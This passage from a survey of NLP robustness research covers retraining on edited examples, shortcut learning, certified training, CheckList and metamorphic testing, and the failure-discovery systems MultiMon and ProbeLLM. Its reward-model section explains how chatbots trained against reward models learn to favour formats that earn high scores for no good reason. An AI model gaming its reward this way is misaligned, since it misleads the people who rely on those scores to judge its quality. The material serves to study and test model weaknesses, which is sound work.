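For each of the two challenges in the top rows, one model closed more than 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training data. The 2018 repair of visual questions looks similar, since the model recovered after training on questions with "which". Spelling errors were harder to fix. Even a version of the model that processed words letter by letter did not improve much, so unfamiliar words were not the only problem.

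A model can close the gap without learning the intended skill. One model appeared to master reasoning about quantities after 100 examples, which is implausibly few. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". A program with three simple rules scored over 80% on the same task. In the reading-comprehension set, the distracting sentence always came last, so a model could improve by ignoring the last sentence of every paragraph. This would explain why the retrained model got worse on ordinary paragraphs, whose last sentence sometimes contains the answer.

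Other studies have found similar losses. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), fine-tuning a model on 100 to 300 altered examples of reasoning about tables improved its results on difficult altered examples but lowered them on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that the original analysis focused on entailment and offers less insight into question answering.

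### Unlearning a shortcut

A model that stops relying on a misleading word doesn't necessarily start relying on the right evidence. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) studied this in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* with an artificial task in which they controlled all the evidence. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers, and the correct label depended on a strong feature, such as whether two adjacent numbers were equal. The weak feature was the number 2. In the initial 200,000 training examples, it appeared exactly when the strong feature did, so a model could label them all correctly just by looking for a 2.

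Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of counterexample and trained 1,191 models on different mixtures. Weak-only examples contained a 2 without the strong feature, and strong-only examples contained the strong feature without a 2. Adding weak-only examples made models better at rejecting a 2 by itself, but had no significant overall effect on how well they recognised the strong feature by itself. When the strong feature was hard to detect, as with adjacent equal numbers, models often stopped using the shortcut without learning to use the strong feature properly.

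Small numbers of counterexamples sometimes did harm. With up to about 2,000 strong-only examples, or 1% of the training data, models seemed to swap one shortcut for another. They had been answering "no" whenever there was no 2, and they began to answer "yes" in such cases, even when the strong feature was also missing. Accuracy rose on the kind of input the researchers had added and fell or stayed flat on others. A developer who tested only the added kind would have overestimated the benefit, and the 2018 sensitivity set has this weakness.

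Strong-only examples are usually hard to collect, but a pair of opposite replacement rules generates both kinds automatically. If "film" is the weak feature, film → movie produces favourable reviews without "film", and movie → film produces unfavourable reviews with it. However, a real review contains many other weak features, which remain in the copies. Once "film" no longer helps predict the label, the model may rely more on some other word that no rule replaces.

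The models in this experiment were small LSTMs without pretraining. A pretrained language model already represents a lot of grammar and meaning, so the strong features may be easier for it to use. Jha and colleagues left that question open.

### Repairs that interfere with each other

A fix for one fault can also cause another. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) shows how with a small example. Suppose a text's score is the sum of the weights of the words A, B and C it contains. Of all the weights that fit its data, the learner chooses those with the smallest sum of squares. From one training text, which contains A and B and should score 2, it learns the weights (1, 1, 0). The original data contains another text, with B and C, that should also score 2. Fitting both gives (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), so a text containing only C now scores 2/3 instead of 0. If a person then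 says that C should score 0, the weights become (0, 2, 0), so correcting C also changes the weights of A and B.

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a system for finding and fixing bugs in a loop. A person and a language model together write tests that the target model fails, the developer repairs the model, and the search starts again. The tests are in effect labelled data, so they can also serve as training examples, as Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* explains. According to Ribeiro and Lundberg, AdaTest helps users fix bugs without adding new ones.

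Khani and Ribeiro found that this was not always true. Their system, CoDev, trains a small local model for each concept a user wants to teach and one global model for everything. GPT-3 writes examples on which the local and global models disagree, and the user labels them. Each label corrects whichever model was wrong. After adding a concept, the system compares the new global model with the local models for all earlier concepts, much as software developers rerun old tests after changing a program. If it finds new disagreements, it asks the user for more labels.

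The comparison used a model that predicts whether two questions have the same meaning. Ribeiro and Lundberg had already used AdaTest to fix several of its faults. For each system, Khani and Ribeiro trained one model on an original concept and another on both that concept and a new concept. They then labelled 50 new examples of the original concept on which the two models' predictions differed.

| Original concept and new concept | Result of adding the new concept | CoDev | AdaTest |
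|---|---|---|---|
| A word equals "not" plus its opposite; modifiers change what a question asks | Right answers became wrong | 7 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| | Wrong answers became right | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| A word equals its synonym; "less" plus a word equals "more" plus its opposite | Right answers became wrong | 9 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| | Wrong answers became right | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

The concepts in the first pair are in tension, since one is that differently worded questions can be the same, while the other is that a small addition can make them different. In that sample, retraining on AdaTest's data made 24 correct answers wrong and corrected two wrong ones. Because the sample contained only disagreements, these numbers don't show how often the new concept changed an answer. They also cover only two pairs of concepts.

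Another of their experiments shows how a biased set of repairs can create a shortcut. They simulated a user who started with ten product reviews. Those mentioning "battery life" were all positive, and those mentioning "my skin" were all negative. Collecting more reviews with the same bias raised accuracy on such reviews from 86.7% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 82.6% to 80.7% on all reviews containing either phrase. CoDev raised the latter figure to 94.5%, because GPT-3 generated examples that broke the pattern. Rule-generated copies could cause the same problem if a developer applied a rule to only one class. For example, if film → flick produced copies only of favourable reviews, "flick" would become a sign of praise.

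### New attacks by people

A harder test of retraining uses examples that people wrote to fool existing models in any way they liked. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) used three rounds of such examples for entailment. They trained a BERT model on the 16,900 examples from the first round, added different kinds of synthetic examples based on that round, and tested the resulting models on all three rounds.

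Two of the methods imitate the human attacks. Direct imitation trains a language model to write a new second sentence from the first sentence and the intended label. Controlled imitation adds a small classifier that steers the text towards that label. The controlled version often recombined phrases from earlier attacks, such as one about a county's growing population and one about a mountain resort.

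| Added training examples | Round 1 | Round 2 (new attacks) | Round 3 (new attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler word substitutions | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack word substitutions | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Controlled imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Without synthetic examples, the model did no better on the new rounds than guessing among the three labels, which would be right about a third of the time. The imitations raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points. Word substitutions lowered it on the first two rounds and barely changed it on the third. On hate speech, where the score ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1, controlled imitation raised the score on later rounds by only 0.02, about one standard error.

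Wrong labels don't fully explain why word substitutions did so badly. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method and found that 51% of TextFooler's had the correct label, compared with 39% for direct imitation and 78% for controlled imitation. Retraining on direct imitation's examples still helped, even though they had the most wrong labels. TextFooler also had the highest attack success rate of the three, so how often a method causes errors is a poor guide to how much its examples help in retraining.

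This is weak evidence against the 2018 repair, because people had vetted its rules and its labels were probably much cleaner. But it shows that practice with one kind of edit may not help with another. The improvement from imitation is also limited. People created all three rounds by the same general procedure, and nobody tested the repaired models against new attacks. The extra training also lowered accuracy on the original entailment datasets.

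### Guarantees against word substitution

Augmentation shows a model only a sample of the possible edits, whereas certified training aims to prove that no permitted edit changes the label. If each word in a 20-word review has eight permitted substitutes, there are 9^20, or about 10^19, versions of the review, far too many to test. One established method, interval bound propagation, draws a box around all the permitted substitutes for each word. It then calculates the highest and lowest outputs that any point in the box could produce, and trains the network to give the right label even in the worst case.

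Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a cheaper calculation. They compute a growth-bound matrix M, in which the entry M_ij is an upper limit on how steeply output i can change with input number j, for any input in the permitted range. If an edit changes input number j by δ_j, then

|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij · |δ_j|

Training minimises a weighted sum of the usual loss and all the entries of M, so the network learns to react less steeply.

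For example, suppose F is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative", and it equals 1.0 for a review. A substitution changes two input numbers by 0.3 and 0.2, and the corresponding limits are 1.5 and 0.5. F can change by at most 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the review stays positive. With limits of 3 and 2, the bound would be 1.3, which is more than 1.0, so the review would no longer be guaranteed to stay positive.

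The table gives results for a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB reviews. PWWS and PSO are attacks that search for damaging substitutes.

| Training | Unedited reviews | Under PWWS | Under PSO | Time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | – |
| Interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 4 min 53 s |
| Growth bounds | 89.6% | 76.8% | 84.3% | 25 s |

Interval bounds lowered this model's ordinary accuracy by 11.5 points, while growth bounds did not lower it and took less than a tenth of the time. But the robustness results come from particular attacks, which provide weaker evidence than a proof. Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% as "certified robust accuracy", 16.7 points better than interval bounds. Both numbers exactly match the results against the PSO attack, and the PWWS attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 76.8%. The inequality provides a guarantee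 only for a single LSTM cell or convolutional layer. Certifying a whole review would require carrying the bound through every word and the final layer, then checking that it is smaller than the margin.

Any certificate also depends on the list of permitted substitutes. Bouri and Saoud permit up to eight of the nearest words in a space of word vectors, and Chiang and Lee found that such neighbours include few true synonyms. A model that provably gives the same output after a swap between words with different meanings is overstable by design. The method also can't cover edits that change the text's length, such as contracting "What is" to "What's" or doubling a question mark. Augmentation with vetted rules can handle these ordinary edits, but it offers no guarantee even for the rules used.

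### Holding out whole rules

To find out whether retraining fixes the cause of the errors or only the errors it targets, a developer would have to test the model on rules not used in training. Similar rules must be in the same group. Among the four visual rules, WP VBZ → WP's and ADV is → ADV's both produce contractions, so training on one and testing on the other would make the test too easy. What NOUN → Which NOUN and color → colour can each form their own group. The developer would retrain the model three times, leaving out a different group each time, and measure how often the omitted rules still change correct answers to wrong ones on new questions.

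The test also needs a comparison model, retrained on the same number of extra, unedited examples. Otherwise, a developer would attribute to the repair changes that came from longer training or a new random start. All the models should be tested on the same questions, limited to those that every model answers correctly before the edit. The numbers below are invented to show how a developer could interpret the results when contractions are the omitted group.

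| Model | Flips from the rules used in training | Flips from contractions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 10% |
| Retrained on unedited copies | 11% | 9% |
| Repaired, if it learned only those rules | 2% | 9% |
| Repaired, if the faults shared a cause | 2% | 4% |

Four rules in three groups provide only weak support for a general conclusion. The 16 review rules would allow a better test if the developer kept opposite pairs, such as film → movie and movie → film, in the same group.

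A low flip rate could also mean that the model's answers no longer depend on the question. To rule this out, the developer can add edits that should change the answer, such as replacing "color" with "shape", and check that it does change. The repaired model may also have new weaknesses that the old rules don't cover, so it is worth rerunning the full rule search on it and having people vet the results.

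## Automated test suites and descriptions of failure patterns

A replacement rule can only describe a failure that comes from swapping one piece of text for another. To look for a wider range of general failures, developers can decide in advance how a model's answers to related inputs should compare, then test this on any text. Or they can collect failures first and ask a language model to describe what the failures have in common.

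### Tests written in advance

Errudite, a 2019 error-analysis tool, let developers write a rewrite rule by hand, apply it to a chosen group of examples and see how the model's predictions changed. Developers used it to test their own guesses about why a model failed, whereas the 2018 program derived its rules from the failures.

Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh then helped to create CheckList (2020), which organises tests by linguistic skill, such as handling negation, and by type. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the prediction, such as replacing the destination in a complaint about a flight. A directional test makes an edit that should shift the prediction in a particular direction. A minimum functionality test checks simple sentences with known labels. Many of the sentences come from templates with slots, including one for negated praise that produces "I don't think,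 given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight."

In *AutoTestForge*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that an annotator needs about an hour to write five to seven templates covering one or two skills, and up to two working days to write a full set. When they ran CheckList on four sentiment classifiers from 2018 and 2019, failure rates ranged from 4.8% for RoBERTa to 28.7% for DistilBERT. The same two models had error rates of 4.6% and 8.0% on an ordinary test set, so most of the difference between them showed up only on the templates.

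In AutoTestForge, language models write the templates. Its sentiment tests had an average failure rate of 30.9%, compared with 16.0% for CheckList, but the comparison is unfair. Xing and colleagues ran every candidate test through five reference models and kept only those where at least one model's prediction differed from the expected label. Those five models must therefore fail at least 20% of the tests on average, however good they are, and two of them were among the four sentiment classifiers compared.

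### Metamorphic relations

Software engineers have used a more general version of the invariance test since 1998. A metamorphic relation is a stated link between a change in the input and the expected change, or lack of change, in the output. For two inputs, it has the form

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

In metamorphic testing, if a model's inputs are related by R_i, its outputs should be related by R_o. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which R_i means that x₂ replaces a word in x₁ with a synonym, and R_o means that both get the same sentiment label. If "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" get different labels, the model has violated the relation. The test doesn't require the correct label, so a developer can run it on unlabelled text.

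"Excellent" is stronger praise than "good", so the relation would not hold for a classifier that returns a score from 0 to 10.

Every replacement rule that preserves meaning gives a metamorphic relation in which the answer should stay the same. Other relations require the answer to change, so they can also expose overstability. For example, replacing a word with its antonym should usually change the answer.

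Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. These include the doubled question mark and a change of tense, as in the rule is → was. The change of tense should alter the answer to a question but not the sentiment of a review.

They ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Hermes 2, all models from 2023 and 2024. The tasks were question answering, entailment, sentiment analysis and relation extraction, in which a model states how two things named in a text are related. The models violated the relations in 18% of about 561,000 tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied much more between relations than between models.

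| Change to the input | Expected effect on the output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Make a noun singular or plural | None | 10% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | None | 11% |
| Switch between active and passive voice | None | 15% |
| Replace words with synonyms | None | 19% |
| Misspell a word | None | 20% |
| Replace words with antonyms | A different output | 27% |
| Remove keywords | A different output | 39% |
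| Swap the two things in a one-way relation | The opposite relation | 80% |

Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be genuine faults in the model. If the same share of all violations were genuine, the models would have failed about 11% of the tests instead of 18%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained about three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how common violations were in that combination.

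Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One edit misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms came from the program that compared the outputs. It sometimes treated two ways of saying the answer is unknown as different answers, and it counted "son" and "successor" as inconsistent descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, though both are true.

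Repeating the tests did little to separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran every violation nine more times, and 62% recurred in most of the ten runs. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of the real faults occurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. This makes sense, because an edit that changes the correct answer should change a good model's answer every time.

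Metamorphic tests also miss errors that a model makes consistently. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held, while in about 10% the original answer was wrong and the model violated the relation. The tests therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. In another 11% of tests, the model violated the relation although its original answer was right, so an ordinary labelled test would have found nothing.

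### Filtering out bad edits

Automatic checks can remove some bad edits before anyone counts the failures. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, measured how much difference this makes for small classifiers (66 to 500 million parameters) that sort film reviews, news or software bug reports.

They first found the word with the most influence on each prediction by hiding one word at a time, as BERT-Attack does. They then either deleted the most influential word or had a language model remove or weaken it, for example by changing "superb" to "good". Another language model estimated whether the original sentence implied the edited one and whether the edited one implied the original. The check used the lower of the two probabilities:

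M(x, x′) = min( P(x implies x′), P(x′ implies x) )

Using the minimum catches edits that either drop or add information. A second check rejected edits that made the text much less probable, and so likely less natural.

The checks changed both the size of the effect and the ranking of the methods. The table gives the share of edits that changed DistilBERT's prediction on film reviews.

| Edit to the most influential word | Before the checks | After the checks |
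|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 17.57% | 1.71% |
| Have a language model remove or weaken it | 7.10% | 2.54% |

Across all the models and datasets, the language model's edits caused verified failures 4.63% of the time, compared with 1.48% for deletion. Deletion had looked more than twice as effective as the language model's edits before the checks removed cases such as a favourable review whose only word of praise had been deleted. Targeting influential words made less difference than the type of edit, since the language model's edits to randomly chosen words still caused verified failures 3.91% of the time.

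"Verified" means only that an edit passed the two automatic checks, and the first was lenient: an implication probability just over 0.08 was enough to pass. One of the paper's illustrations changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This edit scores well enough to pass both checks, even though a sentiment classifier should probably change its answer.

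Crowd workers were more positive about the checks. They judged that the label still applied to 179 of the 189 edits (94.7%) that had passed the implication check. They also judged that it applied to 66 of the 108 edits the check had rejected, so the check discarded many usable tests. The 94.7% may be too high for the verified failures, because the sample apparently included edits that had not changed a prediction. Bad edits are likely to be more common among those that had, as the *Double Perturbation* study found for synonym swaps.

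Chen and Besenk also looked for patterns in 2,320 verified failures. Nearly half of the words that caused them were nouns or names. One classifier depended on the word "bug" and mislabelled reports without it, even when they contained an error message. Another assigned a different topic to a headline about European stocks when the news agency's name, "(AFP)", was removed. Both patterns could be written as replacement rules that delete a word, and the rules' flip rates could then be measured on a whole dataset.

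### Reward models

Errors of this kind matter more in a reward model, a program that rates the quality of a chatbot's answers. Developers train chatbots to get high scores from reward models, so if a reward model gives higher scores to a certain format for no good reason, the chatbot will learn to use that format.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models with 28 types of edit. Each test has a prompt x, a better answer y_w and a worse answer y_l, and the model passes if it gives the better answer the higher score:

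RM(x, y_w) > RM(x, y_l)

The researchers usually made the same edit to both answers and checked whether their ranking changed. This partly avoids the need to define a harmless edit. Putting ten quotation marks around an answer might justify a lower score, but it should lower both scores by about the same amount.

One of their edits exposed a shortcut in the test data. In the original mathematics problems, the better answer always had its result in a box, and the worse answer always had it under the heading "# Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The swap is as mechanical as a replacement rule, but people designed it without searching for edits that would break a particular model. The result therefore avoids the selection effects that inflate the measured flip rates of rules chosen for causing flips.

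Some of the other edits are less convincing. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one, but a reviewer might reasonably mark down a program with misleading comments. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 5.0 points, while the other edits lowered it by 15.9 points.

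They also trained a version that had to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. They compared it with standard training and with data augmentation.

| Prompts | Training | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after edits | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | Data augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | Similar scores for paraphrases | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
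| Difficult chat | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | Data augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | Similar scores for paraphrases | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | Data augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | Similar scores for paraphrases | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, the new training roughly halved the accuracy drop that edits cause on difficult chat prompts. But accuracy on the original prompts fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy on the edited prompts rose by 3.6, so more than half of the reduction came from worse performance on the originals. Ordinary chat and reasoning improved more clearly.

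This experiment comes close to testing a repair on rules left out of training, because most of the edits were not paraphrases. On ordinary chat, the drop caused by the non-paraphrase edits shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points, which suggests that some of the failures had a common cause. Oddly, the drop caused by paraphrases on difficult chat hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4 points). Other researchers have since used the benchmark. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, uses it to compare three ways of training reward models.

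### Descriptions written from collected failures

All these tests require someone to think of the relation beforehand. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a system that starts from failures instead. It looks for faults in CLIP, a model that many image generators of the time used to turn prompts into the embeddings from which they produced pictures.

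If two prompts with different meanings have almost the same embedding, the generator receives almost the same instruction for both, so at least one picture is likely to be wrong. This fault is a case of overstability rather than oversensitivity. Tong and colleagues searched two collections of sentences for such pairs and used a separate language model to confirm that the meanings differed. One pair was "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".

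They gave GPT-4 the 150 most similar pairs and asked it to describe general types of failure, specifically enough that someone could produce new examples. GPT-4 produced 14 descriptions of failures from the two collections, such as ignoring negation, confusing quantifiers like "few" and "many", and missing differences in spatial position.

The next step was to test the descriptions by having GPT-4 write 82 new pairs of sentences from each one. A pair counted as a success if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88. For 12 of the 14 descriptions, at least half the pairs succeeded, and for seven, at least 75% did. A description that only summarised the original 150 pairs would have done badly, because the test pairs were new.

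GPT-4's training data might already have described these weaknesses. To check, Tong and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for descriptions without showing it any failures. Its output included only two of the 14 weaknesses, and pairs written from those descriptions succeeded 29.3% of the time on average. Most of the useful information therefore came from the collected failures.

Similar embeddings do not guarantee wrong images, so two of the researchers also judged images from four generators without knowing which method had produced the prompts. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20% for a baseline that started from random pairs of sentences but was otherwise the same. This comparison shows that the image generators did not fail on just any pair of prompts that GPT-4 wrote.

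A language model can also use a description to write tests on subjects that the original sentences never mentioned. When Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 for examples about the game Pokémon Go, which came out after both collections, it wrote a pair about a team "dominating" and "not dominating" a gym. About 67% of such pairs succeeded.

### Searching for failures and describing their limits

MultiMon could find failures easily because it compared embeddings. A language model's wrong answers are harder to collect, since someone has to know the right answer. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes new questions, gets reference answers by running code or searching the web, and records which questions the tested model gets wrong.

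ProbeLLM starts with questions from existing benchmarks and alternates between two kinds of search. The broad search asks for a question on a topic unlike those tried so far. The local search varies an earlier question, for instance by changing a name or a quantity, to see whether the model keeps failing. Past results determine where to look next. Each earlier question v gets a score

score(v) = p(v) + β · √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

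Here p(v) is the share of new questions generated from v that the model got wrong, N(v) is the number of questions generated from v, and N(u) is the same count for u, the question that v came from. The second term is larger for questions that the search has rarely used, and β sets the weight of this term.

Suppose N(u) is 20. Question A has led to ten new questions with six failures, and question B to two new questions with one failure. With β = 0.5, A scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87 and B scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the program tries B next. With β = 0.1, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.62, so it stays with A.

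After the search, ProbeLLM groups the failures into failure modes, recurring patterns that each cover many errors. GPT-5.2 first writes a short account of how each answer went wrong, and the program computes an embedding from the question and this account together. Two questions about different subjects can then be grouped together if the tested model made the same mistake in both, whereas grouping by the text of the questions alone would mostly sort them by topic.

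A language model asked to describe a group of failures tends to describe it too broadly. To counter this, ProbeLLM shows it a few typical failures from the centre of the group, along with failures from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Suppose the tested model fails on problems in which a price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. Given only these failures, the describing model might conclude that the tested model can't handle percentages. A correct answer to a similar problem with a single 10% rise rules that out and suggests that the tested model has trouble combining successive changes.

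Huang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 with 500 generated questions each. For the MMLU benchmark, error rates ranged from 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-oss-20b to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate comparison of OpenAI's models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure groups fell from 16 to 5. One of GPT-5.2's remaining groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the method deliberately searches for questions the model gets wrong.

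ProbeLLM also found more groups than the original benchmarks did:

| Model | Groups from benchmarks | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

The number of groups is greater even when the number of failures is similar. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, both sets of groups contain about 240 failures. The local search produces many variants of one question, and these form small, tight groups, so some of the groups may reflect how ProbeLLM searches rather than separate weaknesses of the model.

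For the five models with published figures, the share of failures that belonged to no group ranged from 32% for Grok-4.1-fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is some evidence that failures are separate accidents, although a longer search might have found similar failures for some of them.

### How well people validated the descriptions

Five annotators with a computer science background checked each stage of ProbeLLM. They accepted about 94% of the reference answers and agreed with every sampled decision about whether a model's answer was right. When they saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the descriptions 4.3 for faithfulness to the failures, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness.

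The remaining doubtful reference answers (6%) matter most for the best models. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers the question correctly is marked wrong. If 6.4% of all questions had a wrong reference answer and GPT-5.2 answered all of them correctly, those questions would account for more than a fifth of its 29% error rate.

The question writer also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error rate of 31% on questions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 56% on questions from Llama-3.3-70B, an older and weaker model. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM works with different question writers. Another possible explanation for the gap is that Llama wrote more questions with wrong reference answers, and the published human ratings don't separate the two.

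The ratings also don't measure whether a description predicts new failures, a test that MultiMon's descriptions had to pass. The annotators compared each description with the failures it summarised, but a description can fit those perfectly without predicting others. Huang and colleagues trained models on the failures they had found, which improved results on similar questions without lowering general scores, but this tested the collected questions, not the descriptions. A direct test would have a language model write new questions that fit each description and a matched set of similar questions that don't, then compare the error rates.

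### Descriptions compared with replacement rules

A description can cover failures that a word-replacement rule can't, because a rule has to start from a question the model answers correctly. A model that doesn't know about hyperfine splitting will get questions about it wrong however they are worded, and a model that makes a particular mistake in a calculation will make it in any wording.

| | Replacement rule | Metamorphic relation | Description |
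|---|---|---|---|
| Example | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Paraphrases should get the same answer | The model ignores quantifiers |
| Who or what makes new tests | A program | A program or a language model | A language model or a person |
| How to recognise a failure | A correct answer becomes wrong | The outputs break the stated relation | Each new test needs its own check |
| Inputs covered | Those containing the pattern | Those that allow the edit | Depends on who interprets the description |

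These descriptions are flexible, but they can't be applied mechanically. Everyone who runs the rule What NOUN → Which NOUN with the same part-of-speech tagger on the same questions gets the same edited questions, whereas two language models given the same description may write quite different tests. In the MultiMon experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote less effective pairs than GPT-4 from the same descriptions. The wording of the descriptions also mattered. For weaknesses that three language models had all identified, pairs based on GPT-4's descriptions succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 69.5% for pairs based on GPT-3.5's.

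Coverage also depends on how a language model interprets the description. Suppose the description is that the tested model makes mistakes on problems with several percentages. One language model classifies 100 of 1,000 problems as fitting the description, and the tested model gets 40 of them wrong. Another language model also includes problems that mix percentages with fractions, for a total of 180, and the tested model gets 48 of those wrong. The same description and tested model therefore yield a failure rate of 40% under the first interpretation and 27% under the second.

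Developers can reduce this ambiguity by turning a description into code where the failure allows it, as Kim and colleagues did for invalid programs, because a function matches the same outputs whoever runs it. MultiMon's description about quantifiers could become the rules few → many and some → all, each of which should change the picture. Each rule would then have a definite coverage and failure rate. The description of GPT-5.2's trouble with hyperfine splitting can't be turned into code this way, so a developer would have to choose a set of checked questions on the topic and use the same set for every new version of the model.
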